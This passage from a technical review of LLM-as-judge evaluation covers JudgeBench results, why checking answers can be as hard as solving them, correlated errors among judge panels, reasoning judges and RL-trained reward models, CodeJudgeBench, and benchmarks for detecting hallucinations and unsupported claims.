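These results seem to conflict with the common intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but anyone can check quickly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because a solver has to look through a vast number of possibilities while a checker examines only one. Anyone with a reliable checker could solve the problem by proposing answers until one passed, if the search didn't take too long.

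The intuition that checking an answer can be easier than finding one also has some mathematical support. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones even if the language model inside it can't efficiently produce a correct one, using Hamiltonian cycles as an example. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can require an enormous search, but checking one only requires following the route.

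But in Sudoku and the network problem, the question contains everything needed to check an answer, whereas a question about which muscle closes the jaw requires outside knowledge. A judge without that knowledge can't get it by rereading two confident explanations. Chen, Wei and colleagues accept that checking is easier when there is a quick local test, such as looking at the units, trying a boundary case or following one step of a proof. Such tests are common in mathematics, which may be another reason judging was easier than solving there.

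*The Future of Facts* (2026) separates the effort of search from the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Recognising can be easier, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it out of a list. This could help a judge with ordinary factual questions, but it helps much less on JudgeBench's knowledge section, because those questions are multiple-choice and the solver already has a list to pick from.

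A pair narrows the list from as many as ten options to two, but this can give the judge little help because one option is correct and the other is a wrong answer that GPT-4o had just argued for. If a question has eight absurd options and two plausible ones, a solver can discard the absurd ones, so the judge faces the same choice that the solver would have found hard. A reference answer would make judging easier than solving, because the judge would only have to compare each response with it.

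Some evidence that checking answers is easier than solving problems is weaker than it appears. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that models which solved 60 to 74% of code and logic problems were right 76 to 91% of the time when checking answers to them. But the answers came from the same models, so a checker that approved every answer would have been right 60 to 74% of the time. The results show that the models did better than this baseline, but not that they could reliably check answers to problems they couldn't solve.

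### The choice of questions

JudgeBench also selects for difficulty. Its knowledge scores cover only the quarter of the sampled questions on which GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a judge would be right about answers to the whole exam. GPT-4o's score of 56.57% understates its accuracy in everyday judging.

The selection of pairs most lowers the score of the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 20 points lower on its own pairs than on GPT-4o's, partly because Claude's pairs were harder. If each model loses the same number of points when judging its own pairs, the scores on the two sets imply that this effect accounts for about 8 points of Claude's drop and the greater difficulty of its pairs for about 11. GPT-4o would then have scored about 65%, the same as Claude, on pairs as hard as its own but written by another model. That is still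 a low score, so the bias against the generating model can't be the main reason judges did badly.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found a similar result on factual questions. Claude Haiku wrote the answers, and both Haiku and Claude Sonnet judged them. Haiku solved more of the questions than Sonnet (63.3% against 56.7%) but was the worse judge, ranking the correct answer higher 63.4% of the time against Sonnet's 73.5%. On the science questions, by contrast, Haiku judged its own answers more accurately than Sonnet judged them, but the researchers could only use the less reliable comparison across different questions.

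Errors from a strong model are harder to catch, even for judges that didn't write them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. This comparison used problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the difference isn't due to the strong model failing only on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. A strong model more often makes one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasons consistently from it. The wrong answers in JudgeBench came from one of the strongest models of 2024, so more of them probably contained this kind of mistake.

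### Why a panel of judges adds little

If judges made mistakes independently, developers could solve the problem by having several judges vote. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The official label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

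Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ̄*, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.391). The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

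Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, and a panel with one judge from each developer was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely changed the result.

Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may come from the judges reading a sentence differently from most people. For example, the nine judges called too many pairs of sentences contradictions, but they may have been using a different convention for what counts as one. Comparing panels with the best judge is also harsh, because nobody knows which judge is best until their answers have been scored. The average judge was right on 67.5% of items, so using the panel was better than picking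 a judge at random.

Kohli found a similar result on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, so the ambiguous items alone don't explain it. The nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes there, and the panel scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors in judgments of medical conversations. Three language models judged 92 items that one specialised judge had got wrong, and 55.8% of their verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent.

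Neither study used JudgeBench. The closest method to a panel tested on JudgeBench was ChatEval, in which two copies of GPT-4o discuss the responses and then score them. ChatEval got 34.00%, while a single GPT-4o with the most basic prompt got 50.86%. Two copies of one model are far from independent judges, but ChatEval may also have lost points to ties, since it compared average scores out of ten.

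### Accepting plausible wrong answers

Judges may also be too ready to approve. Elasky and colleagues studied this by having a weaker model judge whether a strong model's solutions to 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles were correct. The judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the opinion of a critic, a second copy of the strong model that could agree or disagree with the solution. The table shows how many percentage points the critic added to the share of solutions the judge accepted.

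| Strong model | Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 |

The first two judges had been accepting many wrong solutions that a critic could persuade them to reject. Claude Opus 4.5 instead rejected correct solutions, probably because it could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself. The last two judges hardly changed, because their critics were no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. gpt-oss-20B also did less of its own checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

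The researchers' main comparison also included the strong model's argument for its solution. In the three pairings there where the critic helped, it reduced false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left false negatives about unchanged. Those figures are probably shares of all verdicts, since a ten-point drop among wrong solutions alone would be too small to explain the reported accuracy gains. The critics' own errors were also mostly approvals of wrong solutions.

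Telling a judge to be sceptical does not reliably make it more accurate. The original instructions told judges to treat the solution's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. In a sample of verdicts where Qwen3.5-35B had wrongly turned against a solution, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Removing the sceptical instructions made Qwen3.5-35B more accurate when there was no critic. The same change made gpt-oss-20B less accurate, partly because more of its verdicts were unreadable.

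A judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three recent judges, including GPT-6 Luna, rated explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were barely related to whether the explanations were faithful. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored a valid explanation higher than an invalid one 97% of the time, compared with 62% when asked whether the reasons were true.

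Leniency can explain only part of the low scores on JudgeBench. Being equally lenient toward both responses doesn't change which one a judge prefers. It lowers the score only if the judge finds no fault in either response and chooses by position, or declares a tie where the prompt allows one. Mistral-7B declared a tie in 618 of 700 trials and scored 6.57%.

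## Judges that reason before deciding

Reasoning models scored far higher on JudgeBench than the general-purpose models of 2024. Developers train these models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which lets them test an idea, notice a mistake and start again. Tan and colleagues gave all the models the same prompt, so GPT-4o also wrote its own answer before judging, but with much less reasoning. All the scores below are order-consistent.

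| Judge | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Math (%) | Coding (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
| o1-mini | 58.44 | 62.24 | 82.14 | 78.57 | 65.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.99 | 69.39 | 83.93 | 83.33 | 70.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.09 | 82.65 | 80.36 | 92.86 | 73.14 |
| o1-preview | 66.23 | 79.59 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 75.43 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.34 | 86.73 | 85.71 | 92.86 | 76.57 |
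| o3-mini, high effort | 67.53 | 89.80 | 87.50 | 100.00 | 80.86 |

The o3-mini rows come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because they compare one model at three settings for how long it thinks. o3-mini judged 36 more of the 350 pairs correctly at high effort than at low effort. Of these additional pairs, 20 were logic puzzles, 7 were coding, 7 were knowledge, and 2 were mathematics. At high effort it got all 42 coding pairs right.

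Every judge in the table scored lowest on knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't do extended reasoning, scored 62.34% there, the same as o3-mini at medium effort and more than DeepSeek-R1. Longer reasoning can reveal a contradiction in a puzzle or a bug in a program, but it can't supply a fact about anatomy that the model never learned.

### One model with thinking on and off

GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in more than how long they reason. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen 3 models with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. The models judged each pair in the original RewardBench in both orders. The researchers also gave the non-thinking judges several kinds of help, including worked examples, a rubric (a written list of criteria) and a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The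 table shows the results for the largest model (4 billion parameters). Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the non-thinking judge without help.

| Setting | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average of all four sections (%) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Combining several verdicts | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
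| Seven worked examples | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised accuracy more than twice as much as seven worked examples did, and used less than a quarter of the compute. The examples take more compute because the judge has to reread them for every pair. Counting operations makes thinking look somewhat more efficient than it is, since a model can read a long prompt in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. The compute figure for the reference answer is also hard to compare, because it presumably leaves out the compute Claude used to write that answer.

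The reference answer closed less than half of the gap on the reasoning section. Most of that section is code whose two versions differ by a token or two, and a working reference program doesn't show the judge where the bug is.

On safety, a rubric did better than thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which the judge applies a policy and has little to work out. Thinking raised the score of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 52% to 70% on reasoning but did little on Chat Hard and safety, where its scores stayed below 50%. The researchers describe those scores as worse than random, though both are within sampling error of 50%.

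Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge much less sensitive to the order of the answers. On the reasoning items in a sample of 1,000 pairs, it kept its verdict after a swap 96.4% of the time, up from 76.4% without thinking. Subtracting half the flip rate from accuracy suggests that it was right in both orders roughly 94% of the time with thinking and 65% without. This 29-point gain is larger than the 19-point gain in average accuracy. JudgeBench scores judges by the stricter both-orders rule, so part of the reasoning models' lead there probably comes from changing their verdicts less often after a swap.

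### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

A developer can also train a model specifically to reason about which of two responses is better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *RM-R1* with Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their training data combined a cleaned part of a Skywork preference dataset with 8,000 pairs of programs and about 10,000 mathematics pairs, each labelled with the better response.

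Training began with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. For some of the pairs, o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained why the labelled response was better. The Qwen model then learned to reproduce the explanation followed by the verdict. This stage used only 8,700 examples.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model received a prompt with two responses and first classified the task as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, it solved the problem itself and compared both responses with its own solution. For a chat task, it wrote weighted criteria and applied them. It then chose response A or B, and received a reward of 1 if the choice matched the label and −1 if it didn't. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the correct format, which made no significant difference.

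The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each pair, the model writes a group of *G* judgments, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for judgment *i*, *R̄* is the average of all *G* rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. The algorithm then makes judgments with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A further penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started. If a share *q* of the group reaches the right verdict, the formula gives

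$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

If four of five judgments are right, each right one gets 0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same result. If all five reach the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that pair. The judge therefore learns only from pairs it gets right some of the time. JudgeBench similarly keeps only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently.

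The reward depends only on the verdict, so a bad argument that ends on the right letter gets the same reward as a good one. Even a pure guess is right half the time. Over many pairs, sound reasoning should still be rewarded more often.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of training to questions without checkable answers. It turns prompts with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with a known correct verdict, so the reward is verifiable even when the answer to the original question isn't. The trained judges learned to set out criteria, compare responses with an answer of their own and recheck whether each response was correct. The paper reports that J1 outperforms o1-mini, and on some benchmarks DeepSeek-R1, despite being smaller.

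### Handling order during training

*Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) applied J1's method to medical judging. It randomly swapped the order of the two responses in its training pairs, because a judge could earn reward by favouring the first response if the better one came first too often.

Random swapping removes the incentive to favour a position, but it may not correct a judge that already favours one. If a judge always answers "A", its five judgments of a pair all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. In J4R, Xu, Zhou and colleagues address this by treating the two orders of a pair as equivalent starting points and putting the verdicts from both in one group. A judge that always answers "A" is then right in half of the group. Training makes "A" more likely in the order where it is correct and less likely in the other, which is possible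 only if the verdict comes to depend on the content of the responses.

### What the training adds

The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 83.9% on RM-Bench, while INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger reward model, averaged 70.9%. The RM-R1 model scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, where the best earlier models had reached 73% and 63%.

RM-R1 trailed INF-ORM on the other two benchmarks, scoring 90.9% to INF-ORM's 95.1% on the original RewardBench and 69.8% to its 70.5% on RMB, another benchmark for reward models. Averaged over all three benchmarks, RM-R1 scored 81.5% and GPT-4o 77.7%. The improvement of "up to 4.9%" in the paper's abstract appears to be this gap in relative terms, since the absolute difference is 3.8 percentage points.

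Chen, Li and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average of all four sections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With instructions to write criteria or a solution | 93.0 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
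| With instructions to classify the task as well | 92.3 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With distillation beforehand (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and that distillation helps on every kind of task. Its results don't quite support this for correctness. Reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain on the reasoning section, and adding distillation lowered the score there by about a point, which may be noise. Distillation mainly restored the chat performance that the model had lost.

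Training a judge to explain its verdicts also raises its RM-Bench score by less than the headline results suggest. Chen, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same 9,000 examples. The copy trained to give only the verdict scored 74.8%, and the copy trained to explain it first scored 76.3%. The choice of starting model mattered more. RM-R1 scored 79.1% on RM-Bench when it started from an ordinary Qwen model and 83.9% when it started from one already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason.

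Reinforcement learning alone can make a judge less accurate. When de Oliveira and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 27,000 medical pairs, in which a program had put errors into known answers, average accuracy fell by 6 points. Fine-tuning the model on judgments by Claude Opus 4.6 before reinforcement learning brought accuracy to 81%, the best result of their four training schemes. This combined training raised accuracy from 75% to 84% on tasks with parts to check, such as a clinical calculation or a list of details from a drug trial, but by only 2 points on exam questions. The study used a single small model, but its results fit those of JudgeBench, where reasoning helped far more with puzzles and programs than with knowledge.

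### CodeJudgeBench

By mid-2025 the coding pairs in JudgeBench had become too easy for the best judges. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on them. They built a larger and harder set from 1,055 programming contest problems, using same-model sampling with newer models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set has 5,352 pairs in three tasks:

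- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge sees a problem and two programs, only one of which passes all the tests.
- In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a faulty program with its error message, and has to choose between two attempted fixes.
- In test generation (840 pairs), it sees two test cases, each an input with an expected output, and has to say which output is right.

The judges can't run code. Each judge gets every pair in both orders, and Jiang and colleagues average the two results. Guessing therefore scores 50%, and contradictory verdicts lower the score less than they do under the JudgeBench rule.

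| Judge | Long reasoning | Code generation (%) | Code repair (%) | Test generation (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 74.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| RM-R1-32B | Yes | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
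| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Skywork critic, 70B | No | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |

Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored more than 11 points higher than each of two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges, on both code generation and code repair. On test generation, though, it was barely above chance.

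More surprisingly, training R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as a judge to produce RM-R1 lowered its score by 5 points. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judge training data contain too little code and too much general human preference. RM-R1's good code score on RM-Bench did not carry over to harder programs.

Even with long reasoning, accuracy still varied by up to 14% depending on whether the correct response came first or second. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently favoured the second response, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. In the version of *CodeJudgeBench* published a year later, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that all the models were also sensitive to variable names and misleading comments, neither of which changes what a program does.

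An earlier result helps explain the trouble with comments. Average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3% when the researchers stripped the comments from the programs, and rose to 71.4% when they supplied the complete original response, including the text around the code. Judges evidently use the comments and surrounding text as well as the code, which usually helps a little but also lets false comments mislead them.

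Asking reasoning judges to rate each program separately, from 1 to 5, removes the effect of order but introduces ties. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, gave both programs the same rating in 46.6% of pairs. When its ratings differed, it favoured the correct program 86% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would give it an accuracy of about 69%, compared with 76.9% when it was given both programs together.

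Judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 70% of those it wrote itself. Nearly every judge found Gemini's pairs harder, so most of this drop has little to do with Gemini judging its own work. Still, Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better than Gemini on Gemini's pairs (72%) and slightly worse on Claude 3.7's (87%).

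### Scores in 2026

On JudgeBench itself, the best judges now pick the correct answer in nearly every pair. Cao and colleagues published scores for 21 judges in September 2026. The table shows seven of them, with each model's total number of parameters.

| Judge | Parameters | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 90.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | 89.6 |
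| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7 trillion | 71.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 32 billion | 60.4 |

These scores come from 154 test pairs, a quarter of a collection of 617. Tan and colleagues' original set and the one they generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet together have 620 pairs, so the collection probably mixes the two. Kimi-K3's lead over Qwen3.6-27B is only four pairs and could easily be luck, but the 30-pair gap between Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to be luck.

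Size doesn't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result, since a 4-billion-parameter model beat it by 10 points. Its score is close to those of Llama-4-Maverick and Gemma-3-27B, which have no reasoning mode, so it may have judged without using its own reasoning mode. The low score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, which does reason, may have another cause. Cao and colleagues count unreadable verdicts as errors, and a model that reasons at length has more chances to run out of space or depart from the required format. A model's score under one setup is a poor guide to what it could do under another.

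Each judge saw the pairs in only one order, so the figures aren't directly comparable with o3-mini's 80.86%. They do allow a lower bound on Kimi-K3's order-consistent accuracy. If all its errors became contradictions when the order was reversed, and an equal number of its correct verdicts did too, that accuracy would be about 87%, still higher than o3-mini's score at its highest effort.

In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 96% even with their built-in reasoning switched off or limited. The strongest models may therefore no longer need long reasoning to catch GPT-4o's mistakes. JudgeBench contains none of these models' own mistakes, so it doesn't test whether they can catch those without long reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly perfectly on JudgeBench's coding pairs but 82% on CodeJudgeBench, which suggests that a score can depend heavily on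 the age of the model that wrote the wrong answers.

### Reasoning judges and reward models on RewardBench 2

In Malik and colleagues' results for RewardBench 2, the best evaluator for mathematics was a reasoning judge and the best overall was a reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the math domain with 89.8%, while a trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 84.1%. (There are doubts about how far the reward model's score reflects real skill.)

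The two results are compatible because mathematics makes up only one sixth of the overall score. Most of the other domains test whether a response obeys an instruction, refuses when it should or stays on the subject, and a judge has less to gain there from working through a problem. The math score alone is a better guide for choosing an evaluator for mathematics, although with 183 prompts its margin of error is about 4 points either way.

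More recent judges seem to have caught up with reward models on RewardBench 2 as a whole. Kimi-K3 was right on 94.4% of the 414 pairs that Cao and colleagues drew from the benchmark. Nandakishore measured 95.0% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, also on pairs from RewardBench 2. The two studies used different selections of pairs, so the scores don't show which evaluator is better.

Judges that reason use much more computation than reward models. A reward model writes nothing before it gives its score, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues let a 14-billion-parameter judge write up to 8,192 tokens for each verdict, and its accuracy improved as they raised the limit from 512. A developer comparing two final candidates can easily spare that computation, but it is a serious burden for one scoring millions of responses during training.

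## Detecting factual errors and hallucinations

A judge can often catch a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but to catch a wrong date it has to know the right one or look it up. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or unsupported by the text the model was working from. Deciding whether a claim is true is a separate task from deciding whether a supplied text supports it, as when a judge compares a summary with the original article.

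A true statement can still be a hallucination by the second standard. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid. A summary that calls the asteroid Ryugu is correct, but the name is a hallucination if the article never mentions it.

### What reasoning can do about a missing fact

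Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that a judge never learned, which may be why reasoning judges scored lowest on the knowledge section of JudgeBench. It can help a judge retrieve a fact that it learned but doesn't recall immediately. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that recalling related facts while reasoning can lead a model to the correct answer. But the recalled facts may be false, and the researchers found that false facts in the reasoning made a false final answer more likely. They extracted the facts from 100 reasoning samples per question and checked each fact with a model that could search the web. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites several studies in which long reasoning added unsupported claims or amplified an early mistake.

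### RewardBench 2's factuality scores

In the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, an evaluator must pick the one accurate response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares some of the factuality scores that Malik and colleagues report with the same evaluators' scores in mathematics. LMUnit is an AI judge from the company Contextual AI.

| Evaluator | Factuality (%) | Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
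| LMUnit, 72B | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 85.2 |

The two Gemini models are the best of the five at mathematics and the worst at factuality. One would expect this if reasoning helps less with facts, but the evaluators differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence.

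The reward model scored nine points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though a model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to know more facts. Some of the wrong responses came from models instructed to make subtle errors, so the reward model may be detecting traces of those instructions in the text.

Malik and colleagues kept only the responses on which their two labelling models agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest claims. The scores may therefore overstate how well an evaluator would do on facts that capable models dispute. Mistakes shared by the two labellers also limit the highest possible score by an unknown amount, because all four labels in an item have to be right. If 2% of labels were wrong, independently, about 8% of items would contain at least one wrong label. Not every wrong label would change the result, but the gap between LMUnit and Claude Opus 4 is only 4.5 points.

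### Altered answers to science questions

*ReFACT*, a benchmark by Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), contains 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers. The researchers took well-rated questions and answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had Gemma 2 27B change a fact in each answer by negating a statement or swapping a term, for example "your DNA" for "your RNA". Human annotators kept an altered answer only if it was coherent and false. In the last batch of 400, fewer than 60% passed.

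The labels are still somewhat uncertain. When three annotators checked the same 100 samples, any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. The evidence that the original answers are right comes mainly from the forum's votes and moderation.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.67 when it judged one answer at a time and 0.60 when it compared the true and altered versions side by side. Guessing would give 0.50 on both tasks. GPT-4o would score 0.60 on the pairs if it recognised the altered answer in about one in five and guessed on the rest.

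Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is harder than judging one, which is surprising because a judge comparing answers can see exactly where they differ. The accuracy results are mixed. Three of the nine models did better when comparing, including Gemma 3 12B, which rose from 0.65 to 0.71, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.67 to 0.50. Position bias could partly explain the lower scores, because it can affect a judge only when there are two answers to choose between.

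Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. When the prompt included worked examples and asked for reasoning, Gemma 3 27B's score on single answers fell from 0.71 to 0.64, and Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at about 0.65. None of the models tested had been trained to produce long reasoning, so the result may not hold for reasoning models.

### Newer models and web search

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested newer models on a similar task. They had language models alter names, numbers and details in Wikipedia passages and in texts built from question-answering datasets. A judge sees one text and answers that it contains a hallucination, that it doesn't, or "uncertain", which earns half a point. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whichever of the three it gives.

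This rule can hide a large difference between judges. If *A* is a judge's score and *u* is the share of items on which it is uncertain, its accuracy on the other items is

$$\frac{A - u/2}{1 - u}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the English results.

| Judge | Score (%) | Uncertain (%) | Accuracy when it commits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 16.6 | 91.8 |
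| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 0.9 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 8.5 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.3 | 55.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 0.3 | 53.8 |

GPT-5 mini had a low score, but it declined to judge more than half of the texts and was right on 84% of the rest. It probably skipped the hardest texts, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, which judged nearly all of them. It could still be useful to a developer who can send the skipped texts to a person or a search tool.

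Qiu and colleagues also compared reasoning with search, using five Qwen3 models. Turning on thinking mode made the models better at finding and correcting altered facts, but giving them web search results generally helped more. In one case, a model detected a swapped name because thinking led it to recall that Samsung televisions run Tizen and that webOS belongs to LG. The model had evidently learned this fact but needed reasoning to retrieve it. Even with search results, weaker models could still do worse than the best models without them.

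Accuracy is also well short of perfect on a test that includes natural errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on 1,621 items, some with errors that ChatGPT and Llama models had made naturally and others with errors that GPT-4o had inserted. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.6%, the average of its accuracy on items with a factual contradiction and its accuracy on items without one. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. GPT-6 Sol had to give its verdict without an explanation, and might do better if it could reason or search first.

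GPT-6 Sol scored barely higher, 82.7%, on a separate set where it could read the source text. The small difference suggests that missing knowledge is not the main obstacle, although the comparison is loose because the two sets contain different material.

### Checking a response against a supplied text

The second task matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds documents and a model answers from them. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench for this setting and for summaries. It has 2,000 pairs of responses in eight groups, which follow an order of priorities:

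1. Refuse if the documents don't contain the answer, and answer if they do.
2. Make no claim that the documents don't support.
3. Cover the essential information.
4. Leave out what the user didn't ask for.

Each pair tests one of these, and its two responses are meant to be equal on the earlier ones. A judge has to be right in both presentation orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25% on average. The table shows results for the groups relevant to unsupported claims and the average over all eight groups.

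| Judge | Refusal is right (%) | Support, question answering (%) | Support, summaries (%) | All eight groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | 68.0 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 32.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 20.4 | 83.2 | 70.4 | – |

The paper reports that the best judge, o1, barely reaches 55% on average. That average understates how well o1 finds unsupported claims, because it includes the conciseness pairs, on which o1 scored 15.3% for question answering and 27.0% for summaries.

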